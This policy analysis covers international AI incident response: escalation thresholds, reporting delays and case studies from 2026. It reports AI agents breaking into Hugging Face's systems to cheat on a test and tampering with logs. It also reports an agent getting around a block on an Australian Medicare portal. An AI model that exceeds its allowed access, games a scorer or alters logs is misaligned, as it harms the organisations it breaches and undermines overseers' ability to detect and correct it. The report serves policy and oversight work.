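"We oppose any form of globalist regulation," Trump told the leaders of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. His reason was AI's "tremendous potential", according to TASS's *US opposes global regulations on artificial intelligence, Trump says*. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. In the Shenzhen speech, he also accepted that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management.

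By November 2025, the United States had already rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Chinese President Xi Jinping was then promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. China's leadership of this effort probably gives Washington one more reason to distrust the idea of a global AI body.

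The Trump administration opposes global regulation of superintelligence but supports an incident channel with China. On 15 November it also signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which ten countries promised to cooperate to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The administration seems willing to cooperate with partners it chooses, on terms it has agreed to, but not to accept rules that other countries could impose on American companies.

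That objection would not apply to much of emergency response. If American officials had to warn Brazil that an AI agent was inside its hospital networks, no company would have to change what it builds. But the administration would almost certainly refuse to let a foreign official order an American developer to shut down a model.

The political argument for allied networks is also weaker than it may seem. In late September 2026, the White House asked American developers to stop giving Britain's AI Security Institute their new models before release. Officials reasoned that the United States should test the models first because the companies were American, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Washington had reversed the request by 11 October, after lobbying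 by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. When Bloomberg asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

America's allies don't all share its view of global rules. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make them the main focus of his country's G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release, with a system for reporting incidents, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international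 AI regulator*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, thinks the AI Act is enough to handle the risks from rogue AI. These governments would probably cooperate on emergencies with or without a new authority, but they would want different things from it.

### What existing bodies would have to add

Suppose many banks use the same AI model to trade bonds, and a faulty update makes them all sell at once. Regulators in several countries would see the price fall before anyone knew the cause. Chatham House proposes extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to cover such shocks. An AI protocol could specify in advance which regulator contacts the developer and how the others avoid giving banks contradictory instructions. The regulators would still need someone who could tell whether a faulty model or an ordinary panic had caused the selling.

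CERTs would mainly need better messages and more specialists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes common fields for describing an incident, the systems involved and the harm. It also calls for cross-border specialist contacts, response deadlines and joint exercises. In the power-and-hospital example, country A's CERT could have made its first message more useful by also stating which model the agents seemed to run on and whether anyone had told its developer.

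Health agencies could adapt existing exercises. In April 2026, WHO ran Polaris II, a multinational outbreak simulation that tested how information and staff would move between countries. The organisers could add an AI developer to the next exercise and have it find a suspicious conversation before the first patient falls ill, which would test the period that the health regulations handle worst.

The Five Eyes agencies already issue joint advisories about AI. Their June statement was about a general change in the threat, but in an emergency they would have to tell network operators what a particular attack looks like and how to stop it. They would also have to agree on the text within hours, perhaps by publishing a short warning first and adding details later.

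### The network of AI safety institutes

The obvious candidate for a specialist AI body is the group of government institutes that test advanced models. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET*, they agreed to work on safety research, methods for testing models, common ways to interpret the results, and sharing information with more countries, but the list did not include emergency response.

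In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The announcement by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, concerns the science of testing and gives the network no role in incidents.

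Chatham House nevertheless considers the network the most viable host for rapid-response teams. Under its proposal, experts from allied institutes would help a government diagnose an incident and keep it from getting worse. The institutes have tested models together, and some have agreements with developers that give them access other public bodies lack. Chatham House would build the teams on groups whose members already trust one another, such as the EU, the G7 or the Five Eyes.

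The members would first have to widen the network's mandate, but since 2025 they have moved it towards measurement. Researchers who are good at testing models may also have no experience of working through the night with a power company. Pairing them with CERT staff would help, but somebody has to pay for the teams and decide when to send them. The dispute over Britain's access is also a concern, because a response team that cannot examine the latest American models would be much less useful in an emergency involving one.

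### Who belongs and who does not

The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries in November 2026. Fourteen were established participants in international AI governance and standards, but only seven had fairly stable arrangements for warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

To be one of the seven, a country must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024, and must have either signed an information-sharing agreement that explicitly covers AI or issued AI warnings or guidance jointly with foreign agencies. A country whose only link is its CERT's membership in FIRST or APCERT gets the second-lowest of five ratings. This is sensible, because membership in these networks doesn't show that anyone has prepared for AI.

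The assessors used public evidence up to 31 August 2026 and recorded a "no" where they found none. Secret cooperation between allies would not count, so the count of seven may be too low. But 13 of the 24 countries are rich, so the proportion among all countries is probably smaller. The assessors warn against applying their findings to countries outside the sample.

Membership of the main groups is uneven:

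| Group | Members | Work relevant to AI emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, United States | Intelligence sharing and joint warnings |
| Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Australia, Britain, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United States | Shared testing methods; no stated incident role |
| San Francisco Declaration | Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United States | Protection of critical infrastructure and sensitive technology |
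| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, on China's initiative | Safe AI development is among its purposes |

Eleven of the 24 assessed countries belong to none of the first three groups, even when Germany and Italy are counted as members of the testing network through the EU. They are Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Vietnam. Mexico has already had a serious incident. According to IBTimes UK, researchers at the security company Gambit Security reported that a single attacker had used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to breach nine Mexican government agencies and institutions. Both companies that developed the models are American, but Mexico belonged to none of the three groups through which the United States cooperates most closely.

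### Authority over the model, and countries left outside

Critics also object that none of the existing bodies, not even WHO, can make a developer withdraw a model. National governments sometimes can, as when the United States ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years*.

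Supporters of existing bodies can reply that a new authority would also start without legal power over developers. In October 2026, about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to bdnews24's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Governments would have to give that body any such power, and the American government has said it won't allow global control of AI. Until that changes, a computer emergency response team (CERT) or an allied response team can at least pass a victim's request to the government that has power over the developer.

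That reply is sound for an emergency next month. It is less persuasive over ten years, because a CERT can only make requests, which a government may refuse or ignore. A treaty could at least oblige the governments that had joined it to answer.

The two sides may be closer than they look. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed the scientists' letter, thinks the proposed body would be most useful for sharing information and overseeing incidents, much as the aviation industry learns from accidents. According to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), he told Australia's ABC that countries could report incidents together without adopting a single system of regulation. An existing organisation could keep a register of these reports. The OECD already tracks AI incidents through media reports and has published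 a common reporting framework, though it would need confidential reports from developers to learn of incidents before journalists do.

The case for allied networks is weaker for countries outside them. FIRST and the UN directory of cyber contacts cover many more countries than the Five Eyes, and anyone can read a public advisory. Kenya's membership in the testing network also shows that allied groups can admit poorer countries. But an allied team would go to Mexico or Indonesia only if its members chose to send it. The members could agree beforehand that any country's CERT may ask the team for help, and publish a phone number that someone answers at all hours.

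## Which incidents should trigger an international response

A 24-hour phone line helps only if officials know when to call it. If governments set a low threshold for calling, duty officers could receive hundreds of reports of minor faults and overlook a serious incident. With a high threshold, governments will mostly hear about disasters that have already happened, when there may be little left to contain. Better evidence would reduce both mistakes, but officials rarely have it in the first hours, so they have to decide which mistake to risk.

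Experts have not agreed on which incidents should trigger an international response. At the London expert session, they disagreed about near misses. Somani and colleagues found that AI developers' published safety frameworks don't take a consistent approach to escalation either. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It proposes eight questions for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten real incidents.

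### Eight questions and three outcomes

The questions lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments mobilise to respond together. "Alert" means they share information or offer help. "Discard" means they take no international action, though the country concerned may still investigate.

An official would work through the questions in order:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? If the official is fairly confident that it did not, discard. If the evidence is thin, keep the case open while colleagues look for more.
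2. Does the incident fall in an excluded field, such as defence? The framework excludes no fields, so every case continues.
3. Has one of three especially dangerous things happened? They are expert-level help from a model with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's parameters, if nobody has confirmed containment; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can still correct or shut down its system. If so, escalate immediately, even if nobody has come to harm.
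4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, add up the harm and judge them together. "Recent" means within about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 days for similar uses or victims, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
5. How severe is the harm? The official rates it on a five-level scale in each of ten categories, which range from physical injury to damage to democratic norms. Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any category means escalate.
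6. Is the harm crossing borders? Escalate if it has already occurred in two countries. Also escalate if it is spreading across a border and is either irreversible or impossible to contain without action abroad. If it is spreading across a border but neither condition applies, send an alert.
7. Has permanent damage in one country had consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was this a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If so, send an alert. Otherwise, discard.

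The three immediate triggers work like the World Health Organization's short list of diseases that governments must always report. They save time because nobody has to estimate the damage first.

The order of the other questions is harder to defend. Gomez and colleagues want international action only where a national response is not enough, but they ask about severity before asking anything about borders. Suppose a Japanese company's AI system caused a train crash in Japan that killed 30 people. The official would have to escalate, even if Japan had all the doctors, engineers and legal powers it needed. An alert would be enough here, unless the same system was running trains in other countries.

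### The ten incidents

Half of the incidents escalated:

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code, 2025 | Escalate | Severe harm to critical infrastructure |
| Sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, some of them of children | Escalate | Regulators in 12 jurisdictions were investigating |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Irreversible harm, including deaths, spreading across borders |
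| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| Russian disinformation planted where AI developers would collect it as training data | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent's public attack on a software volunteer | Alert | Could be severe if many agents did the same |
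| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military's AI targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| School shooting in Canada by a ChatGPT user | Discard | AI not considered a cause |

The Moltbook case shows why it is useful to ask about near misses. Security researchers found a database that exposed about 1.5 million access tokens, including some for agents that could make payments. The company secured it within hours, so the actual harm was fairly small. An official who looked only at that harm would have dismissed the case, and other platforms with the same weakness might never have received a warning.

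### An espionage campaign and an alleged poison plot

The espionage campaign by the Chinese-linked group GTG-1002 was the most straightforward case. Anthropic had observed its model carrying out much of it, so Gomez and colleagues were confident that AI had played a part. None of the immediate triggers applied, since the campaign involved no weapon or stolen parameters and Anthropic could still control its model. Gomez and colleagues found no earlier incident with the same cause. They classed the harm as infrastructure damage and loss of privacy, and rated it at level 4 because the attackers had compromised critical infrastructure in several countries. That was enough to escalate the incident, so they did not need to answer the remaining questions.

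Someone could reasonably argue for level 3, because spies usually leave services running. The case would then have gone to the question about borders, where it would still have been escalated because the harm occurred in more than one country. The decision is therefore the same under either rating, but it relies on Anthropic's own account, because outside researchers could not verify the main claims.

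The ricin case is more doubtful. In November 2025, Indian authorities said they had stopped a plot to use the poison ricin and arrested suspects, including a doctor. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case at the first question because they knew of no public evidence that the doctor had used AI. But they described AI's role as "unknown", and under their rules an official who is unsure should keep the case open. They ask whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" status.

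They also did not take some public evidence into account. WaterISAC's *Indago Assessment Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), a private intelligence assessment from the month of the arrests, reports that the doctor used ChatGPT as well as search engines for his research. The claim is brief and drawn from other reports, and it doesn't establish that ChatGPT told him anything useful, since he already had medical training. Even if he did use ChatGPT this way, that falls well short of the expert-level help that would trigger immediate escalation.

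The case had a foreign connection regardless of AI's role. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency charged three people and alleged that handlers abroad with links to Islamic State had guided them (News On AIR, *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot*, 2026).

Discarding the case was premature. An official should have held it while Indian investigators asked OpenAI what ChatGPT had told the doctor, then escalated it if the help was expert-level or discarded it with more confidence if the information was in any textbook. The evidence was split between two countries, which Gomez and colleagues list as a reason for an alert, but their flowchart has no route from the first question to an alert. The mistake would probably have done little harm here because the suspects were in custody. It could do much more harm if accomplices were free or the model was giving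 other users the same help.

The team also departed from the written rules when it discarded the Israeli targeting systems because they were military. The framework excludes no fields, and the team estimated the systems' severity at level 5. If the team had followed the rules in both cases, six incidents would have escalated, two would have produced alerts, one would be on hold and only the school shooting would have been discarded. The team suggests that the framework could refer military cases to other bodies. An AI emergency team might not be able to do anything about a military's choice of targets.

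### Four faults in the current rules

Gomez and colleagues also compared their questions with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 and found that most triggers in both laws require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer might discover the theft within hours but never find out what the thieves did with the model. The team would drop the harm requirement when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences.

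The laws also assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok's users generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A single image might rate level 2 or 3, so an official who judged each image separately would never escalate. The team proposes adding up related incidents, but its time limits for doing so are too short for some campaigns. Investigators linked parts of the Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened, and the framework has no way to reopen an expired period.

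Some thresholds are hard to test in an emergency. One type of serious incident under the AI Act is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To recognize one, an on-call engineer would have to know all those obligations and what breaches each one. The researchers want lawyers and engineers to agree in advance on signs that a developer can measure. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's summary of the research, recommends starting with working definitions, even imperfect ones, and improving them through use.

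The fourth fault concerns ongoing harm. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of problems such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause these problems. But if officials treat them as a cross-border incident, they will have to escalate it every week, and if they don't, they may miss a real deterioration. Banks have a similar problem with fraud, so they expect some losses and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. Gomez and colleagues recommend the same approach for chatbots. Regulators would handle the ordinary level of harm, and emergency responders would receive an alert only if, say, the rate doubled in the days after a model update.

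### Fifty deaths or 100,000 customers

The existing rules also differ widely in how much harm they require. SB 53 sets different thresholds for its four types of critical safety incident. One type uses the threshold in the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Stolen parameters or loss of control count if they cause one death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if no one is injured, provided the deception shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

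The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial companies, uses several smaller measures. Gomez and colleagues compare these rules in detail:

| Rule | How severe the harm must be | Can it apply before harm occurs? | Does it add up related incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for a catastrophe; any death or injury for stolen parameters or loss of control | Only when a model deceives its developer | No |
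| EU AI Act | A death or other "serious" harm, mostly without numbers | Only for breaches of fundamental-rights law | No |
| DORA | Disruption of a critical service that also crosses set thresholds, such as 10% of clients or 100,000 clients, 24 hours, two EU countries, or €100,000 | No | Yes, over six months if they share a cause |
| Gomez and colleagues' framework | Level 4 or 5 in any category | Yes, for the three immediate triggers and for near misses | Yes, over 30 to 90 days |

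Suppose a faulty AI model blocks payments for 150,000 bank customers in France and Belgium for 30 hours and costs the bank €5 million. This would easily be a major incident under DORA, but nobody has died, and the loss would have to be roughly 200 times larger to reach SB 53's damage threshold.

DORA's thresholds, such as a loss of €100,000, would be far too low for an international emergency. They work for banks because financial regulators handle such reports routinely. DORA's method is more useful, because it relies on things an official can usually count in the first few hours, such as the customers affected, the hours of disruption and the countries involved. Hardly anyone can tell that early whether the damage will eventually exceed $1 billion.

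### Limits of the test

The ten-incident test was a paper exercise. The same people designed the questions, chose the incidents and answered the questions, mostly from public accounts written after the events. They had time to think and knew how each incident had developed. The sample is also slightly smaller than ten, because one incident, the planting of disinformation in training data, was part of another, the Russian influence campaign.

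The team chose the incidents to cover different risks and to probe difficult cases. This was a sensible way to find faults in the questions, and it revealed several. But it cannot show how often the framework would escalate the everyday incidents that officials mostly see. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about the danger of too many alarms, which is half of the problem a threshold has to solve.

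Different officials might not rate the same incident the same way. Gomez and colleagues put the combined harm from the Grok images at level 4 or 5 in one passage, but at level 3 in their detailed results. Their ratings for psychological harm from chatbots vary between level 3 and level 4. Both cases escalate anyway because the harm crossed borders. Still, if one team working at its own pace gives two ratings for the same incident, officials in different countries would probably disagree more often under time pressure.

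### The attack on power and hospitals

The table also applies the framework to the earlier example, in which attackers use a model from country C against power systems in country A and hospitals in country B. It shows what officials following the framework would do as they learn more.

| Hour | What people know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The victims have noticed only minor faults. The developer might already see its model attacking them. | No immediate trigger applies |
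| 4 | 200,000 homes in A have no power. Nobody knows whether AI is involved. | Escalate if officials keep the case open and rate the harm at level 4 |
| 10 | A and B find matching traces of the attack. | Escalate, because the harm has reached two countries |
| 20 | Analysts trace the agents to accounts with the developer in C. | Escalate, with AI's role confirmed |

Officials willing to act without being certain of AI's role could escalate at hour 4, or at hour 10 if they consider the power cut less than severe, while those who insist on proof would wait until hour 20. In this example, the rule for uncertain cases matters more than the severity threshold. A government using SB 53's threshold might still be waiting at hour 20, because it would have to confirm more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or estimate the damage.

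In this example, the EU's cyber crisis network would meet at hour 14 whether or not AI was involved, because its threshold depends on the effects of an attack. Cyber officials should therefore not wait for an answer to the framework's first question. They need that answer mainly to decide whether to look for a developer who can help.

At hour 2, the developer can see the attack but not the damage. Gomez and colleagues object to waiting for confirmed harm in this situation, yet their framework's three immediate triggers do not include a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governments could add a fourth trigger for strong evidence that someone is using a model without permission inside the systems of a power company, hospital or similar operator. Limiting it to attackers who have already got in would exclude failed attempts, which are far more common.

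### Where each position would set the threshold

Supporters of national reporting duties can propose a low threshold for reports within a country, because the regulator can sort through them before alerting other governments. Ortega's proposed American regime, for example, would cover any event that weakens a developer's safety claims. A higher threshold would then apply to warnings sent abroad. This arrangement spares other governments minor reports, but it works only if the national regulator recognises when an incident endangers people in other countries.

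The threshold for quiet contact between specialists in the United States and China should be low, and much lower than the threshold for calling a president. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using a technical channel as soon as a foreign connection seems plausible and before anyone makes a public accusation. The two sides could then exchange limited evidence and clarify their intentions. If officials waited until they were sure who was responsible, they would lose much of the benefit.

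A UN mechanism or treaty would need wording that many governments could accept and apply in the same way. The easiest starting point would probably be a short list of events that states must always report, such as loss of control over a powerful model, and a high threshold for everything else. Negotiators would find it harder to agree on a criterion such as harm to democratic norms, because governments disagree about what those norms are. A treaty list would be slow to change as AI improved, unless the treaty let a technical committee update it.

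Those who prefer existing bodies would keep the thresholds that cyber, health and financial officials already use. These officials would need little new training, and an emergency would qualify whether or not AI had caused it. But the theft of a model's parameters, or a runaway agent that has not yet damaged anything, might not meet any of these thresholds. Someone would still have to write rules for such cases and decide which body receives the warning.

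All four groups could distinguish alerts from escalations. A low threshold for short alerts adds little work if recipients can read each one in a few minutes, but an escalation mobilises several governments and takes people away from other emergencies.

### A trial of the thresholds

Gomez and colleagues recommend exercises with policymakers, developers and members of the public. To compare thresholds properly, an exercise should include ordinary incidents as well as famous ones, and people who did not design the framework should run it.

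The organisers could test the competing thresholds on 200 case files, of which perhaps 20 describe emergencies that need an international response. Some cases would be real and others invented, since few AI emergencies have happened. An independent panel would decide beforehand which cases needed an international response. Duty officers from governments, CERTs and AI companies in several countries would each be randomly assigned one threshold, then receive the facts hour by hour without knowing how each case ended. The organisers would record how many emergencies the officers missed, how many false alarms they raised, how long they took and how often they agreed.

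If a low threshold caught 19 of the 20 emergencies with ten false alarms, it would be hard to argue for a higher one, but 100 false alarms would make a much stronger case for a higher threshold or for more use of alerts. Real emergencies are much rarer than one case in ten, so the organisers would also need to test the most promising thresholds on several months of actual reports, without sending any warnings. This would show how many alarms a duty desk would face each week. Governments would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one more emergency, and a small country with three duty officers may choose a different number from the United States.

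## Whether governments would learn of an incident, and its cause, in time

Officials can apply a threshold only after somebody has noticed the incident and told them. In 2026, AI agents from American developers broke into other organisations' systems several times, and in the two best-documented cases no government was the first to find out. In one, the victim spotted the attack within days but couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. In the other, the Australian government learned of the incident only when the developer emailed it nearly three months later.

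The table counts days from the start of each incident.

| Case | Event | Developer discovers its role | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (day 9) | 20 July (day 9), but the victim had already found the attack | 16 July by Hugging Face (day 5); 21 July by OpenAI (day 10) |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (day 54) | 10 September (day 83) | 24 September (day 97) |
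| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July (three to four months) |
| Google's case | May | – | – | Confirmed in September (three to five months) |

### Hugging Face found the attack but not the attacker

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion in the week of 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company removed the attackers and informed law enforcement. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to study and could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the system was using or who was running it.

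OpenAI didn't know either. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Willison, dates this contact to 16 July.) On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. Staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test, but at first saw no connection to Hugging Face.

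The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials, such as access keys, among files the agents had saved, and called Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the attacker the day they compared it.

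OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool flagged the agents, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal server. They took it offline and made repairs, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its incident response managers did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating with one another.

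No rule clearly required OpenAI to tell a government. The attack killed or injured nobody, so it didn't meet SB 53's test for loss of control, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the law's provision on deceptive models applied. If the EU Code's five-day reporting period for serious cybersecurity breaches covered this internal test, it would probably have started on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its models were involved.

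Hugging Face's notice does not name the law enforcement agencies the company contacted or mention any foreign government. OpenAI's account of its initial response lists outside lawyers, security consultants and affected companies, but no government. Since both companies are American, the case is better evidence about detection than about warnings between countries.

### Where 97 days went in the Medicare case

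The Medicare case did cross a border. Early on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent got around the block. It read internal files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

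Australia's systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI found it only because, after the Hugging Face attack, it searched the records of billions of past test and training runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. It said it had spent the intervening time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

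OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox for tips about security flaws. Services Australia's staff opened it about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and began testing the claim after the weekend. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. According to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026), the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, the same day. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email arrived.

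| Who knew about the breach | How long this lasted |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 54 days |
| OpenAI, but not Australia | 29 days |
| Services Australia had the email, but the Prime Minister's office had not heard | 9 days |
| The Prime Minister's office, but not the public | 5 days |

If a law had required OpenAI to report the breach within 24 hours of discovering it, the second stage would have lasted one day instead of 29, and the Prime Minister's office would have heard 64 days after the breach instead of 92. If OpenAI had also written to people who were expecting such messages, that might have saved another week. But more than half of the delay came before OpenAI noticed anything, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part.

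The 29 days were still dangerous, because OpenAI knew how its agent had entered the portal and Services Australia did not. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between a weakness being found and being exploited had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if those figures are rough, a criminal could have found the same flaw while OpenAI was checking its facts.

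High-level contact did not get Australia notified sooner. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, though it isn't clear whether Altman knew of the breach by then. On 26 August, OpenAI promised in its report on Hugging Face to settle who decides on notifying affected parties after future incidents. Its security team had by then known about the Medicare breach for two weeks, and the company did not tell Australia for another 15 days.

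OpenAI had no legal duty to tell Australia. Companies alone decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there had been "no notification at all" before 10 September, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). This implies that the US government hadn't warned Australia either, although the two countries are close intelligence allies. American officials may not have known about the breach.

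### Australia's answer

On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. He said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The published wording is weaker, asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government did not release the review's findings. The review itself creates no duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

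Developers may not resist mandatory reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. Companies that report on time are also likely to receive some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason to report before they have confirmed every detail.

However, Services Australia's record shows that a legal duty doesn't guarantee speed. Auditors examined 165 data breaches that the agency had reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency took 50 days or more to report 117 of them (71%), according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Most of these breaches were not emergencies, but an agency that often takes seven weeks or more to send a routine report would need practice to send an urgent one quickly.

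### Anthropic and Google

Less is clear about the other two cases. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Google confirmed an incident from May. These dates do not show whether either company was slow to notice the problem or slow to tell anyone, and a reporting deadline would help only if it was slow to tell anyone.

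Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. That may be a coincidence, but OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach shows that one known incident can lead a developer to look for others. A regulator could require every large developer to search its records after a serious incident elsewhere. These searches would reveal past breaches that had not come out under reporting deadlines, although, judging by the Medicare review, they could take weeks.

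### What victims and developers can see

Victims struggle to tell an accident from a crime or a state attack because they can see what attackers do on their networks, but usually not what instructions the attackers received. In its notice, Hugging Face considered whether the model involved was a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one without safeguards. It did not raise the possibility that a leading American developer had lost control of its own test. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not name the attacker.

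A developer's logs may show things about an attack that the victim can't determine, such as which model carried it out, what task the model had received, what it wrote while working out its next step, and whether a person directed it towards the victim. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could see that it had asked the agent about health spending and had not told it to hack anything. If a customer had given the agent a list of hospitals to attack, the logs would point to a crime or an espionage operation instead. But they might identify that customer only by a false name and a stolen credit card, which would not rule out a foreign intelligence service. Developers don't have such logs for open-weight models.

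Even with full logs, investigators may disagree about why an agent acted as it did. Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test, in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI also found that the agents were looking for the answers online. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) places more emphasis on the test's scoring system. It reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. This difference matters for preventing a repeat, but an emergency responder mainly needs to know that in every account the agents were trying to pass a test and no human had ordered them to attack Hugging Face.

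The same researchers found that the agents had tried to tamper with logs, so investigators need records from more than one place. OpenAI's files matched Hugging Face's, which made the two sets together stronger evidence than either alone.

### Whether another government would believe the explanation

Even if OpenAI's logs showed no wrongdoing, a foreign government might suspect that OpenAI had edited them. Outside investigators could help, but the review of the Hugging Face attack shows how much they would have to do to satisfy a rival state.

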